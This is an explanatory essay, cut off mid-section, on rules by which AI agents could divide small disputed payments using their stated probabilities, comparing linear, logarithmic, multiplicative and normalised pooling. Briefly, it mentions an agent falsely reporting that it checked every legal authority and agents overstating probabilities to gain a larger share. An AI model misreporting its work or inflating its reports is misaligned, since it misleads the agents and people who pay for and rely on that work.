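# How AI agents should settle small disputed claims using each other's stated probabilities

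## What is in dispute, and what do the stated numbers mean?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. Today, most are language models with access to tools. When agents work or trade with one another, two of them will sometimes both have a claim to the same payment, credit or resource, and neither will know whose it is. If it is worth little, an investigation would cost more than it could recover. One proposal is for each agent to state the probability that the thing belongs to it, and for the two numbers to determine how it is divided.

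In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, described splitting a taxi fare with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When they counted the money for the driver, they found an extra twenty-dollar bill. Each was fairly sure that it wasn't his and told the other to take it. Yudkowsky then asked what initial probability each would have given to the bill being his. Bostrom answered 15% and Yudkowsky 20%, so they divided the $20 in the ratio 15 to 20. Bostrom got $8.57 and Yudkowsky $11.43.

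By the time the two men named their numbers, each had heard the other say the bill wasn't his, which was some reason to raise his own estimate. The question asked for their "initial" estimates, from before they heard this, so that each number would reflect only what that man had noticed himself. If each man had already adjusted his number for the other's opinion, combining the numbers would have counted the same evidence twice.

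### Three disputes between agents

Suppose two coding agents each submit a patch for the same bug. Both patches are merged, the failing test passes, and whichever agent fixed the bug is owed a bounty of 100 credits. Or suppose two agents book the last free hour on a computing cluster through different servers whose clocks differ by a second, and each has a log in which its own request comes first. In a third case, a buyer's agent has put the price of a subtask into escrow, where a third party holds the money until delivery. The seller's agent says it delivered the work, but the buyer's agent disagrees.

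Evidence can conflict even about delivery, which may look easy to check. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a catalogue of failures between agents with private information, includes a simulated escrow dispute in which the order's status was "delivered" while the carrier's record showed a wrong address and a return under way.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking work before payment, describes a harder case in which a specialist agent returns a tidy contract draft and reports that it checked every authority. The payment goes through, but one citation refers to a court case that does not exist. Nobody ran the check needed to determine whether the draft was what the buyer paid for.

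The patch dispute is also hard because the result comes from many steps by several agents, and the step where a change becomes visible may not be the one that caused it. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) studies the reverse problem of finding the agent responsible when a team of agents fails. An early error may show only after other agents have worked on it, a later agent may misread sound input, or someone may repair an early error along the way. The same difficulties arise when assigning credit for a success.

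The bounty is the running example. Agent A states a probability of 0.7 that the 100 units belong to A, and agent B states a probability of 0.6 that they belong to B.

### Two probabilities of one statement

An agent's credence is the probability it assigns to a statement. Its report, or stated probability, is the number it announces. The two can differ because the agent rounds, because it judges its own uncertainty poorly, or because it expects to gain from announcing a different number. Odds express a probability as a ratio, so a probability of 0.7 is the same as odds of 7 to 3.

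An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur over many cases. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), which studies what two AI agents with different private information should tell each other, gives the example that among all the cases in which an agent assigns 0.7 to an action, that action should be correct about 70% of the time. But a calibrated agent isn't necessarily useful. If half of all disputed bounties belong to A, an agent that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help settle any of the disputes.

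The claims "20% mine" and "15% mine" can't be combined directly because "mine" refers to a different person in each. *How should Eliezer and Nick's extra $20 be split*, a later forum post about the taxi story, restates both claims as probabilities of a single statement, "the bill is Yudkowsky's". Yudkowsky gives it 0.20. Bostrom gives 0.15 to the bill being his own, and therefore 0.85 to its being Yudkowsky's. For two agents A and B, let p be A's probability that the item is A's, and let q be B's probability that the item is A's. B's probability that the item is B's is then 1 − q. The problem is to choose a function of p and q that gives A's share, and there are several candidate formulas.

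| | Taxi (A is Yudkowsky) | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| A's claim for itself | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B's claim for itself | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| p, with odds | 0.20 (1 to 4) | 0.70 (7 to 3) |
| q, with odds | 0.85 (17 to 3) | 0.40 (2 to 3) |
| Sum of the two claims | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| p − q | −0.65 | 0.30 |

If the item belongs to exactly one of the two agents and they agree on the probabilities, their claims add to 1. For instance, when A and B both give 0.7 to A, A claims 0.7 and B claims 0.3. The sum minus 1 is p − q, which measures how far apart the agents are and in which direction. A sum above 1 means that each agent rates its own claim higher than the other agent does. This could happen because the agents overstate their claims, or because they report honestly but have each seen mostly their own work. For example, A may remember writing and testing its own patch but have never read B's. A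 sum below 1 means that each agent rates its own claim lower than the other agent does, as in the taxi example.

A low sum can also arise in two less obvious ways. First, the item may belong to neither claimant. In the comments on *How should Eliezer and Nick’s extra $20 be split*, one reader imagines that the two men had checked their wallets beforehand and stated 1% and 3%. It would then be increasingly plausible that the bill was already in the cab, and a 3-to-1 division would look odd. An agent can infer "85% yours" from "15% mine" only once both agents have ruled out that the item belongs to neither of them.

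The other possibility is that the agents have answered a different question. Suppose that each passenger independently puts in one twenty too many on one ride in ten. Before the count, each should give 10% to having made that mistake. If the count then shows exactly one extra bill, each should give 50% to its being his, because one of them must have made the mistake and nothing distinguishes them. A commenter on the same post works through models of this kind and finds that the fair division depends on which of the two probabilities the men meant. Agents can confuse the two in the same way. "How likely was my patch to fix this bug?" and "Given that exactly one of the two patches fixed it, how likely is it that mine did?" can have very different answers, and only the answer to the second belongs in p or q.

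Two calibrated agents that answer the right question can still disagree. Among all the disputes where A reports 0.7 and B's report implies 0.4, the fraction in which the item turns out to be A's cannot be both 0.7 and 0.4. Shi and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, cross-calibration, which requires A's 0.7 to be correct even among the cases where B reported a particular number. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this, so even if both agents have good records, they still need a way to decide what to do when their numbers differ.

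### What makes a dispute small

A disputed item of value V is small if the cheapest check that would reliably show who owns it costs more than V. Even an agent certain of winning would lose by paying for such a check, for example by spending 120 units to recover 100. A large sum can therefore count as small if checking who owns it costs even more.

Payments between agents are also often tiny. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured traffic on x402, a protocol through which agents pay for data and computing with digital dollars. Over 280 days they counted 136.7 million payments on one blockchain, worth $44.1 million in all, or about 32 cents each. They classed 85% of those payments as circular or internal to linked groups of accounts, so the average is a better guide to the size of payments on the system than to what independent agents spend. Fixed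 costs can take nearly all of a payment this small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a flat 30-cent card fee on a 31-cent payment, which leaves one cent before the cost of checking any logs.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a similar threshold for an agent that delegates work. Below a "complexity floor", negotiation, contracts and verification may cost more than the task is worth. The same comparison applies to a dispute afterwards, although the paper is concerned with whether to use an elaborate delegation procedure in the first place. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that the cost of automating a task can fall while the cost of verifying it rises, so that some checks become uneconomic even though they remain technically possible.

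The definition requires a reliable check, which takes more work. In *BLADE* (2026), the best of eight methods for tracing failures named the responsible agent correctly 66.8% of the time on average. Two agents could run such an inquiry and still have about a one-in-three chance of a wrong verdict. Luo and colleagues tested their own method on two collections of records, the longer of which averaged 156 steps per record. It cut token use (the amount of text the model must process) by 66% to 90% compared with the most accurate earlier method in each of four settings. With savings like that, a dispute that counts as small today may be worth investigating next year.

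Applying a rule for dividing the item takes effort. One commenter on the taxi post thought the split should just be $10 each, because working out a finer division and finding the change would take more effort than the difference was worth. Yudkowsky's share was only $1.43 away from an even split, so the objection is a good one for two people with paper money. It is weaker for software agents, which can exchange two numbers and divide a balance to the cent with almost no effort.

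### What the rules assume

For simplicity, the rules for dividing a small disputed item assume that exactly one of the two agents rightfully owns the whole item, and that neither knows which. They also assume that both agents value the item equally and care only about expected value, so an agent is indifferent between 50 units for certain and a 50% chance of 100.

Shared authorship breaks the assumption of a single owner, and it is probably the most common exception. For example, the bug may have had two causes, with each patch removing one. *VerifyMAS* (2026), another method for tracing failures, instructs its model that several agents may be responsible for the same failure. Several agents can also be responsible for the same success. No single agent then owns the result, so "0.7 mine" is not the probability of anything. The agent may well be estimating its share, meaning that it did 70%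 of the work. If B reports a probability, a formula can still combine the two numbers, but the result will be meaningless. The defective contract draft raises a similar problem, because the seller has earned some of the price and perhaps not all of it.

The assumption that both agents value the disputed item equally fails most clearly for computing time. An hour on the cluster may be worth far more to an agent with a deadline tonight than to one that can wait until morning, and dividing it by probability of ownership ignores this difference. The hour may also be useless if split. If agents care only about expected value, they can use a lottery instead, since a 0.6 probability of getting the whole hour is worth as much to A as 60% of the hour's value. But an agent with a nearly empty budget might prefer the certain sum, because one bad draw could stop its work. Both assumptions seem reasonable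 for 100 units of credit among agents that settle many such disputes, but not for a single large item.

### Why not simply talk until they agree?

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem that seems to make a rule unnecessary, because it implies that honest agents with a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Two agents have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. Their current probabilities for a statement are common knowledge if each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these two conditions, the two probabilities must be equal, however different the evidence behind them. In the running example, suppose that A's 0.7 and B's 0.4 are common knowledge, and consider every situation compatible with what is common knowledge between them. A's evidence leads it to 0.7 in each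 of these situations, so the probability over all of them together is also 0.7. By the same reasoning from B's evidence, that probability is 0.4. This is a contradiction, because a single prior cannot give two different probabilities for the same statement over the same set of situations.

The agents do not even need to show each other their evidence. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) explains that two ideal reasoners with a common prior over finitely many possibilities will agree after finitely many rounds if they take turns announcing their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other. But their opening numbers do not determine the probability they settle on. Aumann's illustration is a coin of unknown bias. One person has seen a single toss land heads and gives 2/3 to heads on the next toss; the other has seen one tails and gives 1/3. If each knows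 that the other saw one toss, both move to 1/2. However, someone who has seen three heads and one tails also gives 2/3, with four times as much evidence, and the other person cannot tell this from the number alone. A commenter on the taxi post makes the same point with an invisible ninja who rolled a twenty-sided die and gave the bill to Bostrom with probability 15%. If Bostrom knows this and Yudkowsky is guessing, Bostrom will keep answering 15% until Yudkowsky agrees.

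A rule that takes one number from each agent and stops can miss the answer that a full exchange would have reached. One reason to use it anyway is that longer exchanges can be impractical. Shi and colleagues point out that limits on bandwidth, memory and context length (how much text a model can take in at once) often rule out full sharing, and that one agent may be unable to make sense of another's observations. Trading opinions instead of evidence can also require a lot of communication. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) analyses a version in which the agents announce the action they expect to be best, and proves that the number of bits they exchange can be arbitrarily large even in games of low complexity. For a dispute over 32 cents, a few rounds may already be too many.

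Differing priors are a deeper obstacle. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, review the many ways later work relaxed Aumann's assumptions and conclude that most of those assumptions matter little, except the common prior. They suspect that people disagree largely because each starts with a prior that he reasons better than others do. Two agents built on the same model might come close to a common prior, but agents from different developers, trained on different data, have no particular reason to. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends the agreement results to agents without a common prior, though the exchange may never converge if some agents are uncooperative or malfunctioning.

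The remaining condition is honesty. Aumann's numbers become common knowledge when the two people "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other". A posterior is the probability someone holds after seeing the evidence. The trust need not be complete. Cowen and Hanson note that if both sides see only a small chance of dishonesty or misunderstanding, only a small disagreement can survive. In the taxi that chance was small, because each man was trying to give the bill away. An agent whose share of 100 units rises with the number it announces has an incentive to overstate that number.

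## How can two stated probabilities be combined into one?

If both agents report honestly, their two numbers are evidence about who owns the item and can be combined into a single probability that it is A's. For now, suppose that A's share equals that probability, so a combined probability of 0.55 gives A 55 of the 100 units. *How should Eliezer and Nick’s extra $20 be split*, by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, lists four rules for combining the numbers and gives a reason for each.

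### Four rules

Yudkowsky and Bostrom used the normalised-claims rule. A believes it deserves a fraction p of the item and B believes it deserves 1 − q, so they divide the item in the ratio p to 1 − q. In the running example the ratio is 0.7 to 0.6, so A gets 53.8 units.

The linear pool is the average of p and q. The argument for it is that each agent is equally likely to be the one that reasoned properly. A should get 70 units if A reasoned properly and 40 if B did. They don't know which of them did, so they settle on 55.

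The logarithmic pool also takes an average, the geometric mean of the two agents' odds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies the odds of a statement by a factor that measures the strength of the evidence. The pooled odds are the point where the two agents would meet if each received equally strong evidence for the other's view. A's odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and B's are 2 to 3, or 0.67. Dividing A's odds by 1.87 and multiplying B's by 1.87 brings both to 1.25, which is a probability of 0.555. The method is called logarithmic because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

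The multiplicative pool treats the two reports as independent pieces of evidence and gives both full weight. The odds start even, A's report moves them to 7 to 3, and B's report multiplies them by 2/3, which gives 14 to 9, or a probability of 0.609. In the comments, Garrabrant compares Bostrom to a sensor that identifies the right owner 85% of the time. If the sensor identifies Yudkowsky, this multiplies the odds that the bill is his by 17/3, whatever they were before.

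| Rule | Combined probability that the item is A's | Taxi: Yudkowsky's share of $20 | Running example: A's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised claims | p / (1 + p − q) | $11.43 | 53.8 |
| Linear pool | (p + q) / 2 | $10.50 | 55.0 |
| Logarithmic pool | √(pq) / [√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))] | $10.87 | 55.5 |
| Multiplicative pool | pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] | $11.72 | 60.9 |

All four rules give the larger share to the same agent in both cases, and in the running example their results differ by at most seven units. The normalised-claims rule gives that agent more than the linear pool does in the taxi example, and less in the running example. Under the linear pool, A's share exceeds one half by half the difference between the claims. The normalised-claims rule divides that excess by the sum of the claims, so its split is more equal than the linear pool's when the claims add up to more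 than 1, and less equal when they add up to less.

### Conditions for a good rule

To choose among the rules, Garrabrant lists conditions that he thinks a rule should meet. He also considers a second problem, in which one person gives probability p to one hypothesis and q to another, then learns that the two are equivalent and needs a single probability for both. Garrabrant believes the answer should be the same as for the two passengers, since they trust each other and should leave the taxi with the same probability. Some of his conditions are easier to justify for the single person.

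| Condition | Normalised claims | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If both agents give the same probability, the result is that probability | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Swapping the names of the parties changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Swapping which agent reported p and which q changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An agent that is certain of its claim gets the item | no | no | yes | yes |
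| More confidence never lowers an agent's share | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Small changes in the reports have small effects | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Four reports combined in pairs give the same result whatever the pairing | no | yes | yes | yes |

The normalised-claims rule gives a different result when the two agents swap reports. Suppose A now gives a probability of 0.4 that the item is A's, and B gives 0.7. The two numbers are the same as before, but A's share rises from 53.8 to 57.1 units. This difference would make no sense for a single person who learns that two hypotheses are equivalent. It is less clearly a fault with two agents, because an agent's report about its own work may deserve different treatment from its report about the other's. Garrabrant did not check this rule against the pairing condition, but a few trial values show that the rule doesn't meet it.

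Neither the normalised-claims rule nor the linear pool gives everything to an agent who is certain, so both fail the certainty condition. If A is certain and B gives A 0.4, A gets 62.5 units under normalised claims and 70 under the linear pool. Garrabrant thinks that a passenger who knows he put the bill in should get it back. A commenter objects that people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong. One passenger might say that he put the extra twenty in, and the other might reply that he was 99% sure he had done so himself. Under the certainty condition, an honest agent that rounds 0.99 up to 1 would take everything. If both agents are certain that the item is theirs, they can't both get it, and the logarithmic and multiplicative pools are undefined, so a convention is needed, such as returning 0.5.

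The multiplicative pool fails the first condition because two reports of 0.7 for A combine to 0.845. Garrabrant objects that the agents could apply the rule again to their new, identical probabilities, reaching 0.967, and continue toward certainty. But the second application counts the same evidence twice, a mistake Yudkowsky avoided by asking for initial estimates. Agents must therefore apply the multiplicative pool only once, to numbers they formed separately. Garrabrant accepts that it is the only reasonable rule if the two sources are independent, but he worries that the agents don't know how independent their sources are and may disagree about that too.

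Of the four rules, only the logarithmic pool meets every condition, but Garrabrant doesn't conclude that it must be the right rule, because rules outside the four meet them too. A rule will meet them if it applies a continuous, steadily increasing function that treats positive and negative values alike to each agent's log-odds, averages the results, and then undoes the function. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds unchanged. Cubing them first would also satisfy the conditions, and in the running example it would give A 65.6 units, more than any of the four rules. Cubing gives extra weight to reports far from one half, and A's 0.7 is further from it than B's 0.4. The conditions don't determine how much weight such reports should have.

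### How did the extra bill get there?

The commenter who modelled the passengers' mistakes used the model to derive a rule. Suppose that each passenger counts his money with more or less care. Let a be the probability that A, counting as he did, puts in an extra twenty by mistake, and let b be the same for B. Each man knows his own probability, but for the other he knows only the average over all ways of counting, g. Then exactly one extra bill turns up. From A's point of view, the probability that he erred and B didn't is a(1 − g), and the probability that B erred and he didn't is (1 − a)g. A's claim for himself is therefore

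a(1 − g) / [a(1 − g) + (1 − a)g].

Anyone who knows g can calculate a from this claim and b from B's claim. The commenter then divides the bill in the ratio a to b. When g is close to 0, the result is the multiplicative pool. When g is 1/2, each claim equals the error probability behind it, and the result is the normalised-claims rule. When g is close to 1, both men almost certainly erred, a and b are nearly equal, and the split approaches $10 each. The commenter found no principled way to choose g, but it shouldn't be tiny, since a mistake did happen, or very large, since both men were surprised. Setting g to 17.5%, the average of the two stated probabilities, gives Yudkowsky $11.65.

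There is an error in the last step of the derivation, which is attractive because it seems to explain three different rules with one number. A's mistake accounts for a single extra bill only if B made no mistake, so the bill should be divided in the ratio a(1 − b) to b(1 − a). With this correction, g cancels out and the multiplicative pool is right for every value of g.

The running example provides a check. With g at 1/2, a is 0.7 and b is 0.6. The probability that only A erred is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that only B erred is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The ratio is 14 to 9, as under the multiplicative pool, whereas the commenter's formula gives 7 to 6. The correction also removes the difference the commenter found between two readings of the stated probabilities. The multiplicative pool gives the same answer whether both men report their chance of having made a mistake at all or their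 chance of having made the only one.

A ratio of a to b would be correct if a and b were average rates. Suppose that stray bills turn up in A's money an average of 0.7 times a month and in B's 0.6 times, at random and independently. If exactly one turns up in a month, the odds that it is A's are 7 to 6. But how often an agent does something is a different quantity from how likely it is to own a particular item.

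The corrected model gives the multiplicative pool because it makes the two men's evidence independent once we know who owns the bill. If we know the bill is A's, we learn nothing more about how carefully B counted by finding out how carefully A did. The overall error rate then doesn't affect the result, but overconfidence or a source of error common to both agents would. Because people tend to be overconfident, the commenter suggests moving both reports toward 50% before combining them. Halving both agents' log-odds and then applying the multiplicative pool gives exactly the logarithmic pool.

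### Shared and separate evidence

Philosophers have studied the multiplicative pool as a rule for revising one's opinion after hearing someone else's. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls it "Upco". The paper accepts that an ideal reasoner would treat the other person's number as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. But this requires knowing in advance how likely the other person would be to state each number if the statement were true and if it were false. Few reasoners have such probabilities for everyone they might meet, so the paper offers Upco as a shortcut that often comes close to the Bayesian answer.

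The main attraction of the shortcut is that two people who each have some reason to believe a statement can end up more confident than either was alone, which Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. For example, two reports of 0.7 combine to give 0.845. An average can't do this because it never exceeds the higher of the two reports. In a dispute, synergy appears when both agents favour the same owner. If A and B each give a probability of 0.7 that A is the owner, and they have looked at different evidence, the combined probability should be above 0.7.

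*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses a coin like Aumann's, with every bias equally likely at the start, to show that the right combined probability depends on whether the experts saw the same evidence. Two experts each see one toss land heads and give a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will land heads. If they saw the same toss, the combined probability should still be 2/3. If they saw different tosses, two tosses have landed heads, and the combined probability should be 3/4. The experts state the same probabilities in both cases, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can be right in both.

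The multiplicative pool is wrong even for the separate tosses, because it combines 2/3 and 2/3 into 4/5 instead of 3/4. The two tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but not given only the result of the next toss, which leaves the bias uncertain. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each possible bias gives exactly 3/4 for the next toss. *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, shows more generally that multiplicative pooling is specially suited to opinions about chances, where it can yield the same result as Bayes' rule. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes multiplicative pooling as adding the other person's evidence to one's own. Ownership of a particular bounty is a single fact rather than a chance, so the agents can't assume that the same result holds for them. They have to ask whether their evidence would be independent if they knew who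 the owner was.

The best combination varies continuously between complete independence and complete overlap. Neyman analyses a model in which each expert receives a noisy signal that points toward the truth on average, and proves that the best combination is a weighted sum of the experts' log-odds. For two equally good experts whose errors have correlation r, each weight is 1 / (1 + r). This gives the multiplicative pool at r = 0, where both weights are 1, and approaches the logarithmic pool as r approaches 1 and the weights approach 1/2. In the running example, A's share falls from 60.9 units with independent errors to 57.3 at r = 0.5, and to 55.5 as the errors become identical. For reports as moderate as these, misjudging the overlap changes an agent's share by about five units at most.

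It can be hard to tell how much evidence two agents share, even when they have looked at the same thing. Easwaran and colleagues discuss two people who sort day-old chicks by sex and can't explain how they do it. They look at the same chick, and one gives a probability of 0.7 that it is male while the other gives 0.9. They have the same sensory information but may be responding to different cues. If so, the multiplicative pool gives 0.955. If they are responding to the same cue, a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 is more sensible. Two agents that read the same merge record are in a similar position, and two copies of one model are more likely than two people to respond to the same cue.

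The evidence that agents share can also be a base rate. If two people know that a die is fair, each gives a six odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying their odds gives 1 to 25, although neither has told the other anything new. The multiplicative formula in the table avoids this mistake only when the odds were even before either agent looked at its own evidence. Otherwise, the agents must divide the product of their odds by the starting odds, so that the base rate counts only once.

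A mistake about the base rate can matter far more than the choice among the four rules. Suppose both agents know that A is the owner in 80% of disputes like theirs. The starting odds are then 4 to 1, and A's report of 0.7 is lower than the base rate, so A's own evidence counts slightly against it. Dividing 14 to 9 by 4 gives 14 to 36, and A's share falls from 60.9 units to 28. The linear and logarithmic pools would still give A about 55 units.

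Sometimes two stated probabilities leave out the evidence needed to settle a claim. Neyman gives the example of two random bits and the question of whether they differ. Someone who knows only one bit can only assign a probability of 50%, even though the two bits together give the answer. In the dispute over computing time, each agent may know exactly when it sent its own request but not when the other did. Both then report 0.5, and every rule splits the hour equally, although comparing the two timestamps might have settled the dispute.

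### Averages and scoring rules

When agents don't know how far their evidence overlaps, they can average their probabilities and accept that the result may be too cautious. Theorists have compared the linear and logarithmic pools by how each behaves when new evidence arrives. Suppose that after A and B have reported, they both see a test log that is twice as likely to exist if A fixed the bug as if A did not. The agents could revise their own numbers and then combine them, or combine the old numbers and then revise the result.

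Under the logarithmic pool, A's share is 71.4 units whether the agents revise their numbers using the log before or after combining them. Under the linear pool, it is 69.7 if they revise first and 71.0 if they combine first. The multiplicative pool gives 75.7 if they combine first but 86.2 if each agent revises first, because the log then counts twice. A pool that gives the same answer in either order is called externally Bayesian. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) credits the property to work by Christian Genest in 1984 and calls logarithmic pooling the most natural method that has it. This property is a practical advantage for agents that settle some disputes before a shared record becomes available and others after.

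The linear pool has its own advantage when there are three or more claimants. The combined probability that the item is C's depends only on the probabilities the agents gave to C, not on how they divided the rest between A and B. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, cite a 1980 proof that the linear pool is the only method that has this property and also leaves the probabilities unchanged when all the agents agree. With two claimants, every method has this property, because a probability for A fixes the probability for B.

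Treating each claimant separately isn't always desirable either. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides nearly all the probability between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have good evidence that the monster is under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed a probability of only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%. An agent that can rule out one of three claimants has similarly strong evidence, and much of it is lost in the linear pool.

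Garrabrant's conditions allow a family of averages, each using a different scale. Neyman and Roughgarden showed how to choose among such averages by matching each to a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster expects to score best by stating its credence. The Brier score corresponds to the linear pool, and the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, corresponds to the logarithmic pool.

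Suppose an outsider must state one probability that the bounty is A's and will be judged by its Brier score, where lower is better. If it picks one of the two agents at random and repeats that agent's number, its average score is 0.225 if the bounty is A's and 0.325 if it is B's. If it states the linear pool, 0.55, it scores 0.2025 or 0.3025, which is better by 0.0225 in both cases. No other number guarantees as large an improvement. Stating the multiplicative pool, 0.609, would improve the score by 0.072 if the bounty is A's but worsen it by 0.046 if it is B's. The linear pool's guarantee holds whatever evidence the agents have and however much of it they share. The multiplicative pool lacks this guarantee but gives a better result when the agents' evidence is independent.

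The choice between the two averages then depends on how much small probabilities should count. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the logarithmic score treats 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different, while the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. The pools differ by only half a unit for the moderate reports in the running example. They differ far more when one agent is almost sure. If A gives 0.1% to the item being its own and B gives 50%, A gets 25 units under the linear pool and about 3 under the logarithmic pool. If A is calibrated, its 0.1% reflects very strong evidence and B's 50% reflects none, so 3 units is much closer to what A's evidence supports. If A often gives 0.1% to things that turn out to be true, the linear pool is safer.

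In *Scoring Rules and Epistemic Compromise* (2011), the philosopher Sarah Moss also uses scoring rules to define a compromise. She argues that two people should each use their own credence to calculate the expected score of every candidate probability, then adopt the one with the best average expected score. She presents this as an alternative to splitting the difference, but the two methods give the same answer if both people use the same proper scoring rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score. Averaging their expected scores is then the same as calculating one expected score from the average of their credences, and a proper scoring rule makes that average the best choice. The compromise can move away from the midpoint when the two people value accuracy differently, for example when one cares much more about errors near certainty. Two agents that settle small claims under a common protocol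 would presumably share a scoring rule, so Moss's method would lead them to the linear pool.

### What pooled forecasts show

Neyman reports that in forecasting experiments, logarithmic pooling has typically done better than linear pooling on real questions, and that moving the pooled forecast further from the prior also improves it. The underlying studies date from 2014 and 2021, before language models became serious forecasters.

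Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested pooling on language models. They took the forecasts of 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and formed 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered the same set of more than 1,000 questions. They identified the best model in each group by its Brier score, then combined the forecasts of every pair of weaker models (1,121 pairs) to see whether a pair could match or beat the best model.

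With equal weights, the linear and logarithmic pools performed about equally well. The linear pool matched or beat the best model for 70 pairs (6.2%), and the logarithmic pool did so for 52 (4.6%). The logarithmic pool came within 5% of the best model's score slightly more often, for 375 pairs compared with 345 for the linear pool.

The difference was much larger when Peng and colleagues fitted the weights to half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The fitted linear pool matched or beat the best model for 315 pairs, and the log-odds pool did so for 84. In one group of nine models, most of them released in 2024, linear pooling had a better Brier score than log-odds pooling on all 28 pairs, by 0.018 to 0.038. The best single model in that group scored 0.180, the best log-odds pair 0.173, and the best linear pair 0.152.

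This is weaker evidence for linear pooling than it appears, because the fitted pool was not a plain average. Its weights did not have to add up to 1, and in the best pair of that group they added up to only 0.68, so the pool turned two 50% forecasts into 34%. Lowering every forecast helps if the models overestimate how often events happen. The log-odds pool had no constant term, so it could move two agreeing forecasts toward or away from 50% but always left a pair of 50% forecasts at 50%.

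Peng and colleagues checked whether rescaling alone explained the benefit of combining models. They recalibrated the weaker models one at a time, and the best of these matched the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups. Combining therefore helped, but the comparison between the two fitted pools was still uneven.

The same weights would make no sense in an ownership dispute. If both agents thought the item equally likely to belong to either of them, A would get 34 units and B 66, and the shares would be reversed if the statement were "the item is B's" instead. In a forecasting question, one answer may be more common than the other, but the labels A and B are usually arbitrary. The fitted linear pool violates Garrabrant's condition that swapping the names should change nothing. The comparison with equal weights is more relevant to disputes, and it gives little reason to prefer one average over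 the other.

Peng and colleagues did not test the multiplicative pool directly, but their fitted log-odds weights provide evidence about it. The logarithmic pool gives each model's log-odds a weight of 1/2, while the multiplicative pool gives each a weight of 1, for a total of 2. In the best log-odds pair of each group, the two weights added up to between 0.8 and 1.1 in 13 of the 16 groups, and never to more than 1.58. The multiplicative pool would therefore have produced forecasts that were too extreme on these questions. The models may have relied on much the same information, or they may each have been overconfident, but the weights alone can't distinguish these explanations.

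Two other papers from 2026, as Peng and colleagues summarise them, suggest that overlap is at least part of the reason. Aitchison and colleagues found that forecasts from frontier models can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker but more diverse models can add a lot of information. Igor Douven combined forecasts from fifteen language models and found that aggregators trained on past questions, including a neural network, beat both the individual models and classical pools. Disagreement between the models was an important source of the gain.

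Two agents in a dispute may share less evidence than two forecasters do. Models that predict an election or a share price draw largely on the same public information, while each agent in the patch dispute knows mainly its own work. This is a reason to move from the logarithmic pool toward the multiplicative pool, though less so if the agents share an underlying model or have read the same logs. Forecasting data can't show how far to move, because forecasters predict outside events rather than judge their own work.

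The better results with trained weights are also hard to carry over to small disputes. Neyman and Roughgarden give an algorithm that learns weights for the logarithmic pool. If the experts are calibrated, its average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed weights as cases accumulate. But it needs the outcome of each case to adjust the weights. In forecasting, the outcomes become known when the events occur, but in a small dispute nobody pays to find out who owned the item.

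## Should the division follow the combined probability?

Suppose the agents have combined their reports, by whatever rule, and agree that the item is A's with probability P. Giving A a share equal to P is only one option. One commenter on the taxi post had assumed, on first reading the story, that Yudkowsky would take the whole twenty because he was the more likely owner. Another saw no reason to divide the money in proportion to the probability.

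There are four main ways to settle the dispute. A proportional split gives A a share of P. Winner-take-all gives everything to the likelier owner. A weighted lottery gives A everything with probability P, and otherwise gives everything to B. An equal split gives each agent half, regardless of P.

Under winner-take-all, the four pooling rules always produce the same winner, because each puts P above one half exactly when A's claim for itself is larger than B's. The base rate can still change the winner. With the 80% base rate from the earlier example, the multiplicative pool puts P below one half, so B takes all 100 units instead of A.

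### Two measures of error

All four methods hand out the whole item, so a mistake destroys nothing and only puts value in the wrong hands. Let s be A's share as a fraction of the item. If the item is A's, the fraction 1 − s goes to the wrong agent. If it is B's, the fraction s does. The expected fraction in the wrong hands is

P(1 − s) + (1 − P)s = P − (2P − 1)s.

When P is above one half, the expected absolute error falls steadily as A's share rises, so winner-take-all, which gives A everything, minimises it at 1 − P. The proportional split has an expected error of 2P(1 − P), which is larger because 2P is more than 1.

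The answer changes if each error is squared before averaging:

P(1 − s)² + (1 − P)s² = (s − P)² + P(1 − P).

Only the first term depends on s, and it is zero when s equals P, so the proportional split is now best. This is the Brier score with the share s in place of a forecaster's stated probability. A forecaster judged by absolute error would do best to state 0 or 1.

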